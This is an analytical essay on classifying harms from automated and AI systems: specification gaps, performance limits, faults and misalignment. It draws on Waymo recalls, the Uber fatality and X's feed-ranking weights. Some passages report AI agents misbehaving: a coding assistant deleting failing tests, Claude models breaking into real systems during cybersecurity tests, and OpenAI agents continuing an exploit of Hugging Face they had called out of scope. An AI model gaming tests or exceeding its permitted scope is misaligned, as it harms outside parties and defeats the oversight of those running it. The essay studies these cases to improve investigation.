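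Other failures are closer to faults. Idaho built a formula to set the amount of Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities, but had to discard two-thirds of its initial records because of data-entry errors and nonsensical figures. Raji and colleagues call this an implementation failure. Whether it was a fault in the engineers' sense depends on whether anyone had specified how accurate the data should be.

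Failures after deployment include attacks by people who want the system to fail and what ISO calls reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year, which greatly increased the chance of a false match.

Two kinds of failure in the taxonomy fit the engineers' categories badly. The first is the impossible task, such as inferring from a face whether someone is a criminal. A better camera or more careful specification would not help, because the data have no plausible connection to what is being predicted, so it would be wrong to class the failure as a limit of current technology. The second is misrepresentation, where what the seller tells the buyer differs from what the product does. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's facial recognition product on its default setting,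 and it falsely matched 28 members of the US Congress to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%, although its own marketing had used 80% or 85%. ISO's concept of foreseeable misuse covers the over-trust that can result, but the standard was not written to deal with sales claims.

Raji and colleagues also criticise alignment research. They argue that worrying about misspecified objectives presumes the industry can get AI systems to carry out any objective it clearly states. In 2022 they called the fear of losing control to intelligent agents extremely premature. The incidents of 2026 described below show that this assessment is out of date. But their underlying point holds however capable AI is, because an incompetent system can do harm whatever its goal, while a bad goal becomes dangerous only when the system is competent.

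### Tests for an investigator

An investigation should begin with the behaviour, without assuming a cause. *What's Really Different with AI?* recommends this for cars. Engineers can establish that driving too fast past parked vehicles is hazardous before they know whether the car does so because of an electronic failure, a limited sensor, a learned component or the specification.

Investigators also have to determine what people intended without relying on how things turned out. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) warns that after an accident, people can describe almost any harmful consequence as "unintended", which makes misalignment a catch-all explanation. The paper's example is an AI system that invents the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Its action would have seemed aligned by the standards of the time, but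 if transformers later contributed to severe harm, someone judging only by results would have to call the system misaligned. Courts face a similar problem in negligence cases, where they judge conduct by what people could have known at the time. Investigators of AI harms can likewise rely on requirements, instructions and risk assessments that predate the harm.

If a person deliberately used the system to do harm, the case is malicious use, although the system may still have lacked a safeguard it should have had. Otherwise, an investigator can ask four questions.

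- Did the behaviour depart from the specification? If so, there may be a fault, and the investigator should look for a defective part, a coding error or corrupted data. If every component is in order, the specification may have demanded more than the technology could deliver.
- Would more capability or information have prevented the harm? A yes points to a performance insufficiency. Engineers can sometimes check by rerunning the scenario with the missing information supplied, for example by telling the car's planner that the object ahead is a sign.
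- Would a better specification have prevented it? To make this more than hindsight, the investigator should be able to state the missing requirement and show that the system could have met it.
- Was the system pursuing an end that nobody gave it? A yes means misalignment, and this is usually the hardest answer to support.

The answers for some of the cases discussed so far look like this:

| Case | Departed from specification? | More capability or information? | Better specification? | An end nobody gave it? |
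|---|---|---|---|---|
| A broken radar misses a car | Yes | No, it needs a repair | No | No |
| A brake reacts to a road sign | No | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Cruise control follows too closely because of an incomplete distance requirement | No | No | Yes | No |
| A coding assistant deletes the tests a program fails | Not from the literal request | Probably not | Perhaps | Yes, a clean test report |

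More than one answer can be yes, so the questions do not assign every case to a single category. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that investigators of advanced AI need to trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or their interaction, and should not automatically blame the objective.

The paper also gives a stricter version of the question about specifications. Let π be a policy, a way of choosing actions. G_H(π) is how well the policy does by the human objective, and G_S(π) is how well it does by the specified criterion. The investigator has to ask whether maximising G_S can select a policy that violates what people require. A difference between G_S and G_H does not demonstrate a dangerous defect, because the two will differ for almost any real system.

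A flawed criterion can be harmless until a new action becomes available. Suppose a robot vacuum is scored on the grams of dirt it collects in a room that contains 10 grams. If the robot cannot damage its bag, it can score at most 10, and it does so by cleaning the floor. The criterion leaves out everything else people care about, but this has no bad effect. Under the same criterion, a robot that can puncture its bag and collect the dirt five times can score 50 while leaving the floor dirty. Even then, as the paper points out, the defect does not allow anyone to predict that a particular robot will find and choose that action.

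Comparing more and less capable versions of a system can help to tell a performance insufficiency from a bad objective. If the harm shrinks as capability increases, limited competence was probably the cause, whereas growing harm suggests a problem with the objective. A better classifier brakes for fewer road signs, but a better optimiser may be more likely to discover the trick with the bag. Großmann cites 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation of an imperfect measure first improved performance by a more trusted standard and then made it worse. Comparing versions gives only suggestive evidence, because developers usually change other things between them.

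### A mixed case

Between July and September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

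The configuration error was a fault, since the test environment was not the one the testers had intended. It was outside the models, and fixing it would have prevented these break-ins. But investigators who stopped there would miss how the models responded to the error.

The question about information is harder to answer. The models had been told something false about where they were, and the truth might have stopped them. But they also had evidence that the statement was false. If they weighed that evidence badly, the result looks like a performance insufficiency, much like a camera system misclassifying a road sign. If they would have carried on regardless of the evidence, better judgement about their surroundings would not have helped.

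A better specification might have helped. The tester could have instructed the model to stop and ask as soon as a target appeared to be real, which is easy to write and does not require foreseeing the particular configuration error. But a model that discounts evidence that a target is real might not detect when the instruction applies.

The most contentious question is whether the models pursued a goal that nobody had given them. They were carrying out tasks that the testers had set. On Christiano's definition, an assistant that sincerely believes a break-in is only an exercise may be trying to do exactly what is wanted. Anthropic's verdict makes sense under a broader standard, where disregarding signs of real damage is itself contrary to what the developers intend. Both readings fit the facts Anthropic reported. The mixed result is still useful in practice because it shows that the testers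 need to correct a configuration and add an instruction, and that the developers need to train away a tendency. None of these measures makes the others unnecessary.

The last question has a clearer answer in the case of a July 2026 incident, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Großmann reports that the independent evaluator METR called it a "misalignment incident". One agent had written that the exploit was "outside intended scope", then added that the task was impossible, that its peers were doing it and that they should continue. Telling this agent that the attack was unwanted would have given it no new information, because it had already written as much. Investigators will seldom find evidence this direct. The agent's remark that the task was impossible suggests that the evaluation's design deserves scrutiny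 too.

### Are these really different things?

Specialists in dependability, the study of what makes computer systems trustworthy, may regard functional insufficiency as a redundant category. In the standard taxonomy that Avizienis and colleagues published in 2004, a bad specification is already a kind of fault. ISO concedes in the introduction to ISO 21448 that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, which come from the design or development process rather than from wear or chance. Czarnecki and Kuwajima take roughly this approach, calling functional insufficiencies "safety faults" and tracing the errors and failures that follow.

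ISO separates functional insufficiency from faults because the two need different remedies. This reasoning holds up well, even though "fault" can correctly be used in a wider sense that covers both. *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains that functional safety assumes a specification of safe behaviour, while work on the intended functionality has to supply one. Both jobs are still necessary under the wider meaning of "fault".

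Widening the meaning of "fault" to include a classifier's blind spot also doesn't enable anybody to find it with older methods such as inspecting the design. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that classical assurance requires a thorough understanding of how critical components work inside, which specialists consider infeasible for machine learning.

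A more serious objection is that a misspecified objective belongs to two categories at once. The vacuum's designer left something out of the specification, so the case is an insufficiency of specification, but it is also a classic example of an alignment failure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places misspecified objectives under specification and warns that even subtle errors can have unacceptable results if a system optimises rigidly for the literal wording.

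Insufficiency of specification and misalignment overlap, and no definition can remove the overlap without distorting one of the two concepts. The definitions can still separate cause from result. "Insufficiency of specification" describes something the designers did or failed to do, while "misalignment" describes what the finished system pursues. Either can occur without the other. Cruise control with an incomplete distance requirement follows too closely, and attributing a goal to it adds nothing to the explanation. Misalignment can also arise without a faulty specification. Großmann distinguishes misspecified training objectives from goal misgeneralisation, in which a model remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal there. In that case, the objective may have been adequate for every situation that came up in training.

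When a system's behaviour is both a functional insufficiency and a misalignment, an investigator should use both labels. A likely example is a recommender system whose designers told it to maximise engagement. Correcting the objective fixes the designers' omission, but the developers also need to check what the retrained system has learned to pursue, because this may differ from the corrected objective.

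The remaining objection is to the phrase "works as designed". Nobody designs the millions or billions of numbers inside a learned model one by one, and there may be no specification of what the model should do with a given input. According to *Safe AI* (2022), machine learning is particularly successful in tasks that people find difficult or impossible to specify concisely, such as translation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is fairly easy to describe which picture tiles contain a traffic light, but that for many other tasks designers cannot capture what they want in precise mathematical language. Czarnecki and Kuwajima observe that even in cars, a planner's output, unlike a detector's, has no true answer to compare it with.

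"As designed" is a weaker description of a learned model than of an airbag. For the model, it can only mean that the training process, the data and the hardware were what the developers intended, and that the behaviour is what such a process produces. Corrupted training data would then be a fault, while a gap in clean data that nobody had thought to fill would be a functional insufficiency.

An investigator can still compare behaviour with requirements, as long as the requirements apply to the whole system. *Safe AI* separates safety specifications for the system from those that engineers derive for its learned components. Engineers can specify that a car must not hit pedestrians, even though they cannot specify the correct response to every arrangement of pixels. In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) similarly extend the idea of intended functionality from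 cars to AI in general. In their example, software that screens job applications must classify applicants correctly without discriminating by gender. This partial specification is enough to show that a system that rejects qualified women has an insufficiency.

A partial specification protects people only against the harms that somebody thought to include. The list of harms may be reasonably complete for a translation program or a screening tool, but it will have large gaps for an assistant that answers questions on any subject. Investigators will then often have to decide whether an unwritten requirement was obvious enough to count. Competent investigators could disagree about that, which is a good reason to make developers publish their requirements before release.

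### Defects in law

Courts have dealt with a similar distinction for decades. In US product liability law, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. It has a design defect if the seller could have reduced the foreseeable risks by adopting a reasonable alternative design. Inadequate instructions or warnings can also make a product defective. A broken radar resembles a manufacturing defect, and a radar with too narrow a field of view resembles a design defect. If no available sensor could have done better, an injured person may have to argue instead that the company should have restricted where the car could drive or warned the car's owners.

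Software does not fit the pattern perfectly, because a coding error makes a car depart from its intended design, as a manufacturing defect does, but affects every car of the model, as a design defect does. Companies therefore have a reason to care how they describe an update such as Honda's.

Consumer protection law covers misrepresentation, which the engineering standards hardly address. Raji and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without showing that the seller meant to deceive. It can also act against practices likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that countervailing benefits do not outweigh.

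The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale. An injured person does not have to prove whether a fault or a functional insufficiency caused the harm, because the legal test compares the product's behaviour with what people may expect from it, and the company's own specification is not decisive. The directive also recognises medically certified damage to psychological health, so a claim need not involve the kind of physical injury that the car standards address.

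## Perception and driving systems

Engineers devised the category of functional insufficiency for cars, so it should be easiest to apply to driving systems. The public record is also unusually good, because US investigators publish their findings after serious crashes and a company that recalls a vehicle must tell NHTSA what was wrong with it and what the remedy is.

In an early case, on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for pedestrians outside crossings. Each time the classification changed, the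 software stopped using the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid braking for false alarms. When the software determined that a collision was imminent, this delay used up nearly all the time left before impact.

The system's design did not allow for people outside pedestrian crossings, which was an insufficiency of specification, and Herzberg walking across the road was the triggering condition. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the test driver looking at a phone instead of watching the road, and criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent such inattention. Both findings fit ISO's account of indirect misuse.

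### Three recalls

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. It filed three recalls between December 2025 and June 2026, and the filings show no broken sensor or other part in any of them.

The earliest case concerned school buses. US drivers have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign, is out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped, but some drove on too early. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars had a feature to keep them from getting in the way of "priority vehicles" such as buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. Based on these predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle,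 and would move off to clear the way.

The software ranked the duty to keep out of a bus's way above the duty to stay stopped for it, which is an insufficiency of specification. The triggering condition was a stop at which the software predicted that the car was in the bus's way. The August release increased the number of scenarios in which the ranking mattered, but it was not a triggering condition because it was not part of the driving scenario.

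If the car was not really in the way, the predictor also had a performance insufficiency. The wrong prediction and the bad ranking of the two duties would then have formed a multiple-point insufficiency, because neither does harm alone. The prediction is harmless in a vehicle that stays stopped regardless, and the ranking can do harm only when something brings the duties into conflict.

Waymo reversed the ranking and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. The company believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

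On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio (location from Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones*, 2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and carried on at reduced speed. According to the report, the defect was that on faster roads, the cars might slow for such water without stopping.

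The triggering condition was deep water on a faster road, and the insufficiency was the car's response to it. This looks like another insufficiency of specification, because a car that has detected water it may be unable to cross has enough information to stop. The word "potentially" suggests a performance insufficiency as well, since the software apparently could not tell whether the water was passable. Waymo could require the car to stop whenever it is unsure, but the car would then also stop for some harmless puddles, possibly with fast traffic behind it.

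On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is specified to operate, but did not change how the car responds to water. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May, and NHTSA (2026) told it to submit an amended report once it could describe one.

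The construction-zone recall involved both kinds of insufficiency. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, says the cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed for one or both of two reasons. They might fail to recognise the zone, which is a performance insufficiency if the software recognised such zones as well as its technology allowed. They might also give the wrong priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which is a specification insufficiency, similar to the ranking that led cars to pass school buses.

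In Phoenix, the triggering conditions included ramp-closure signs that the cars did not recognise. In the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between the cones that closed off the next lane. The filing does not report how many of these cars failed to recognise the zone and how many prioritised another hazard.

Waymo's software update addressed both reasons by improving recognition of construction zones and raising their priority over other freeway hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one, which reduces the danger even if recognition remains imperfect. Alongside the update, Waymo improved its advance information about planned construction and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

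### The freeway ban

Waymo's cars went back on the freeway in late June, and by October some were again entering closed lanes. The dates below come from Waymo's June recall and from two reports on its November recall, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
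|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had new operational measures in place |
| 18 May | Seven entered lanes under construction in the Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall on 8 June |
| 16 to 29 June | | Waymo installed the software remedy and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
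| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes | Waymo updated the software on 6 November to "reduce exposure" to such lanes |
| 9 November | Three entered lanes closed off with cones | |
| 10 November | One drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were holding back traffic | California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide |
| 19 November | | Waymo filed two more recalls |

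California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Rivers reports that the reason was "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers were present. The recall for closed lanes covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents. By the end of November it had no final remedy and was keeping its vehicles off freeways in the interim.

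The other November recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision. The Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

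If the car moved off because it could no longer detect the officer, it lacked a requirement to treat an instruction to stop as in force until somebody withdraws it. The car would have treated something it could not detect as something that no longer existed, as a tracker does when it drops an object after several missed frames. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

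### When the behaviour comes back

The closed-lane incidents recurred, which suggests that the June remedy did not cover every condition that could lead a car into a closed lane. Waymo said the November recall arose from "unusual circumstances", which is consistent with that explanation. A remedy can work for the cones and signs the engineers studied but fail at a closure with a different layout.

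Alternatively, a later software release may have undone part of the remedy or introduced a new insufficiency with the same result. The eight incidents that Rivers and Wilkins report occurred on or after 1 October, more than three months after freeway driving resumed. If no such incidents occurred in the summer, investigators should look for something that changed in the autumn, but the date is not evidence of a change if Waymo only began counting in October.

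The number of incidents can also stay the same even when a remedy has worked. If an update halved the rate of incidents per mile but the fleet then drove twice as far on freeways, the count would not change. Waymo was growing quickly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), on software from before November 2024, covers 1,212 vehicles, about a quarter of the number in the November 2026 recalls. To judge the June remedy, investigators would need to know how many closed lanes the cars encountered and how many they entered, both before and after it.

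The incidents are also not independent of each other. Five of the six in Phoenix happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so one badly placed row of cones could account for several incidents. A month with few or no incidents might therefore mean only that the cars did not encounter such a closure.

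Despite these reservations, the three entries on 9 November show that the 6 November update was not enough. The DMV did not need the exact rate to conclude that Waymo had not yet solved the problem. Keeping the cars off freeways is a sensible measure while engineers look for the cause, because it works even if the cause is unknown, although it removes part of the service.

The same behaviour can recur for a different reason, as happened with school buses. On 12 January 2026, about two months after the remedy, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still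 out.

The November 2025 update had corrected a ranking, and nothing in the NTSB's preliminary account suggests that the ranking caused this incident. The remote agent gave a mistaken answer, which is a foreseeable error, and the car acted on it without any check that prevented it from passing the bus. The missing safeguard is arguably an insufficiency of specification. The incident also gives a practical reason to follow Putze and colleagues' advice to add up every route to a harm, because closing one route leaves the probability of the others unchanged.

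Austin's school district reported further incidents, including one involving a bus on a special-needs route two days later. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall remedy was adequate. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. NHTSA can establish from this that the behaviour continued, but it would have to sort the later cases by cause to decide whether the remedy itself failed.

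### Was the school-bus behaviour a bug?

A sceptic could reasonably call the school-bus behaviour a bug, since it appeared with one software release and Waymo issued another to stop it. Programmers call this a regression and usually look for the line of code that caused it. NHTSA also calls the behaviour a defect.

The regulator's use of the word "defect" does not show whether a system departed from its design, because US vehicle safety law applies the word to problems of performance as well as of construction, components or materials. The same form covers a cracked axle and a car that does not stop at a flood. In its letter on the construction-zone recall, NHTSA (2026) classed the component as self-driving software, under electrical systems, which shows where the problem was but not what kind it was. The filings estimate that 100% of the recalled vehicles have the defect, but either a coding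 error or a gap in the specification would produce that figure, because the cars share their software.

Waymo's account supports classifying the behaviour as a functional insufficiency. The feature for priority vehicles existed before August 2025 and did not cause this behaviour until the prediction method changed. The remedy changed which duty came first, and in the filing Waymo mentions no code that departed from its design. However, the filing's field for describing the cause is blank, as in the flood and construction-zone filings, so the classification depends on what Waymo wrote about the behaviour and the remedy.

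Three kinds of internal record would help to decide:

- The requirements in force in August 2025. If they said that a stopped school bus takes precedence over keeping out of the way, and the software did the opposite, the cause was a fault. If they said nothing about the conflict, or ranked the duties as the software did, it was an insufficiency of specification.
- A replay of the recorded encounters with the old and the new prediction method. If the new method is better overall but worse around stopped buses, that points to a performance insufficiency. If engineers trace the wrong predictions to a coding error, such as a distance in feet that the program treats as metres, the cause was a fault.
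- The design documents for the change in August. They would show whether the engineers knew that the priority-vehicle feature relied on these predictions, and what accuracy they had assumed.

The distinction between a fault and a functional insufficiency is useful only when investigators compare a component with the detailed requirements its engineers worked from. Waymo must always have required its cars to obey the law on school buses, so a car that breaks that law could be said to depart from its specification and therefore to have a fault. But if a requirement that general is enough, so is "do not brake without a reason", and an emergency brake that reacts to a road sign also has a fault. Almost every functional insufficiency would then be classed as a fault.

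On the public evidence, the school-bus case is most likely an insufficiency of specification, though the internal records could change that classification. The flood case is clearer because the filing describes a car that detected the hazard but responded inadequately, and in Waymo's account no release preceded the incident. The construction-zone filing lacks the detail needed to assign a cause to each incident.

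Engineers can correct the school-bus behaviour as a bug, but if they treat it as a badly specified ranking, they also have reason to check which other duties can override a legal obligation to stop or stay out. Six months after the school-bus recall, Waymo reported that its cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of construction zones. A review of all such rankings might have found this error earlier, but the filings do not show whether Waymo carried one out.

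### How often the cause is a fault

Companies file recalls only for serious problems, so recalls are a poor guide to how common functional insufficiencies are. Test drives provide a broader sample. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report each "disengagement", when the human driver takes over or the system switches itself off. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) states that 14% of the disengagements investigated came from faults and 69% from functional insufficiencies.

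These figures come from the study by Fu and colleagues that also used road-test videos. The two papers share several authors. Fu and colleagues classified more than 2,500 disengagements from California's reports for 2021 and found that insufficiencies caused about five times as many of them as faults did, which agrees with the two percentages. The remaining 17% includes reports too unclear to classify and cases that Fu and colleagues set aside because the system had correctly disengaged without any danger.

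The method probably undercounts faults. Fu and colleagues classified a disengagement as a fault only if the company clearly reported a software, hardware or other systematic fault. The reports varied in detail, and the researchers call them "often ambiguous". If a company wrote only that the car had failed to detect a pedestrian, the cause might have been a limited detector or a coding error in a good one. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to the software.

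The videos provide a partial check. In 32 videos of nine brands of driving system, Fu and colleagues found 71 scenarios with an output insufficiency. They judged that 62 of these (87%) could have become dangerous if the driver had not intervened or other road users had behaved differently. None of the cars displayed a warning of an internal fault at the time. But an undetected fault would not have produced a warning, so this evidence is also biased towards insufficiencies.

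Fu and colleagues ran three driving systems through the same simulated city junction in clear weather and recorded 42 output insufficiencies, 23 of them missed objects. The most capable system, Baidu's Apollo, detected a fast cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed its path, while a simpler system, Autoware.Auto, detected the cyclist earlier. But 17 of the 23 missed objects came from openpilot, a system intended for highways. Much of the total therefore reflects a system operating outside its design domain, and is weaker evidence of how well such systems work within it.

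The five-to-one ratio of insufficiencies to faults is plausible for prototypes in 2021 under a trained driver's supervision. It does not measure the share of crashes that insufficiencies cause, because most disengagements do not end in a crash and a driver may take over out of caution. It also may not describe Waymo's cars in 2026. Even if the study misclassified half of the faults as insufficiencies, insufficiencies would still outnumber faults, 55% to 28%.

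### Safer on average

Waymo has issued recalls, but it says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers cites. Claims Journal reports the company's broader claim that its cars do better than comparable human drivers and greatly reduce injury crashes.

The recalls address hazards and the crash comparison counts injury crashes, so the two do not conflict. The school-bus behaviour Waymo described in its 2025 recall and the closed-lane incidents it reported in November 2026 caused no collisions, so neither counts against the company in the comparison. A car can pass many stopped buses before a child steps out in front of it. NHTSA and the DMV were responding to hazards of this kind.

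An average can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over a certain distance and Waymo's cars have 5. If an insufficiency then adds 10 crashes in which cars hit construction workers, the total rises to 15, still 85% below the human total. The public as a whole remains much safer with the robotaxis, but people who repair freeways may be in more danger than before. Because ISO's definition of unreasonable risk refers to a society's moral concepts, this risk could be judged unreasonable even though there are fewer crashes in total.

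Human drivers set a low standard in some of these situations. A Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the stopped bus in Austin on 12 January. Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses and still decided on the 2025 recall. That was the right decision, because Waymo could correct its whole fleet in less than two weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers. The fleet's shared software had also allowed one release to introduce the behaviour in every car.

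Restricting such cars could cause more injuries than it prevents. When Waymo stops driving on freeways, some of its passengers will travel with human drivers, who by Waymo's account have more injury crashes on average. But that average covers all roads, and whether California's ban reduces injuries depends on how Waymo compares with human drivers on freeways, including near construction. The DMV had to decide while workers were already exposed to the hazard, and city rides could continue in the meantime.

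Some crashes should be judged against what a careful driver would do, rather than an average one. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries (NHTSA, 2026). The car could not have detected the child through the SUV, but other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful driver would slow down outside a school in case a child ran out, and investigators can ask whether the specification required the car to do the same.

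## Recommender systems

Recommender systems have no requirement as obvious as a self-driving car's need to avoid hitting pedestrians. A company may want people to spend more time on its site, while users may want to hear from friends, follow the news or get to bed on time. Ranking software that works as designed can serve one of these goals at the expense of the others.

### How software ranks a feed

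Twitter wrote in 2023 that its software had to reduce about 500 million daily posts to the handful that a user sees. The software first collects candidates, which are posts the user might want. On X, as Twitter is now called, some candidates come from accounts the user follows and others from accounts they don't. One model ranks them all, according to the notes to X's published code (X, 2026).

For each candidate, the model predicts the probability that this particular user will take each of several actions, such as liking the post or replying to it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight for that action and adds up the results:

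score = Σ weight × P(action)

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. The software compares a friendly post with a quarrelsome one:

| Post | Likes | Replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 10% × 1 = 0.10 | 1% × 10 = 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Quarrelsome | 3% × 1 = 0.03 | 3% × 10 = 0.30 | 0.33 |

The quarrelsome post wins, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it.

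Real formulas have more terms. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code X released in August 2026, describes about sixty predictions for each post, including how long the user will look at it and whether the user will mute or report its author. The software selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows 35. It also lowers the scores of posts from strangers by a quarter and spaces out posts by the same author.

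In that release, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5, the same ratio as in the example. The ratio has varied a lot. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a file in the 2023 code made a reply worth 27 retweets and a retweet worth two likes, so a reply counted as much as 54 likes.

A high weight on replies does not prove that X values arguments. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability of an action, so a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score much. In the example, replies contribute as much as likes to the friendly post's score only because their larger weight makes up for their rarity.

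### What the formula leaves out

A reply adds the same amount to the score whether the user enjoyed the exchange or wrote in anger. The formula has no term for whether the user would, on reflection, be glad to have seen the post. If this omission contributes to harm, it is an insufficiency of specification. The triggering condition is a post that people reply to because they object to it, and the hazardous behaviour is that the feed keeps showing them such posts.

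Better prediction does not correct this and can make it worse. Suppose an early version of the model underestimates the chance of a reply to the quarrelsome post at 1.5%. The post then scores 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18 and ranks below the friendly post, which scores 0.20. When engineers improve the model so that it predicts the true 3%, the quarrelsome post ranks first. The feed has improved by the company's measure, but a user who dislikes quarrels was better off with the less accurate model.

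By contrast, a more accurate model reduces a performance insufficiency. If the software keeps showing football clips to someone who isn't interested in football because it counted a few accidental taps as interest, a more accurate model will show fewer of those clips.

X could object that its formula accounts for dislike, since it subtracts points based on the predicted chance that a user will mark a post "not interested". Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, gives the August weight for this as −43.2 in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. With X's August weights, the friendly post scores 0.10 and the quarrelsome one 0.165, but the order reverses if the quarrelsome post's predicted chance of being marked "not interested" is about 0.15 percentage points higher than the friendly post's.

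A ranking formula that counts negative feedback can demote unwanted posts, but only when people use the controls that record their dislike. Someone who just replies angrily and scrolls on hasn't used them. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in Twitter's 2023 code, but thought more explicit and intuitive controls would be far better.

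A company that wants to rank by what users endorse can collect the data by asking them. X's code already reserves a position in the feed for an occasional survey. The answers would be sparse, and a model would have to predict the rest, but the existing predictions work that way too. The omission therefore doesn't seem to be a limit of technical capability, as it is for the car that needs a sensor nobody can build.

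### What users say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking matched its users' stated preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users. For each user, they collected the top ten tweets from the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

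The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about their opponents (0.17). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. The standard deviation here measures the normal variation among tweets in the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

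Overall, users wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets (0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. These results suggest a gap between what keeps people on the site and what they say they want, although Twitter did not measure time spent among these 806 users. The small overall preference for ranked tweets counts against the claim that ranking serves users badly in general.

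Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made of the tweets each user had said they wanted, which was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. However, attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the user's own side.

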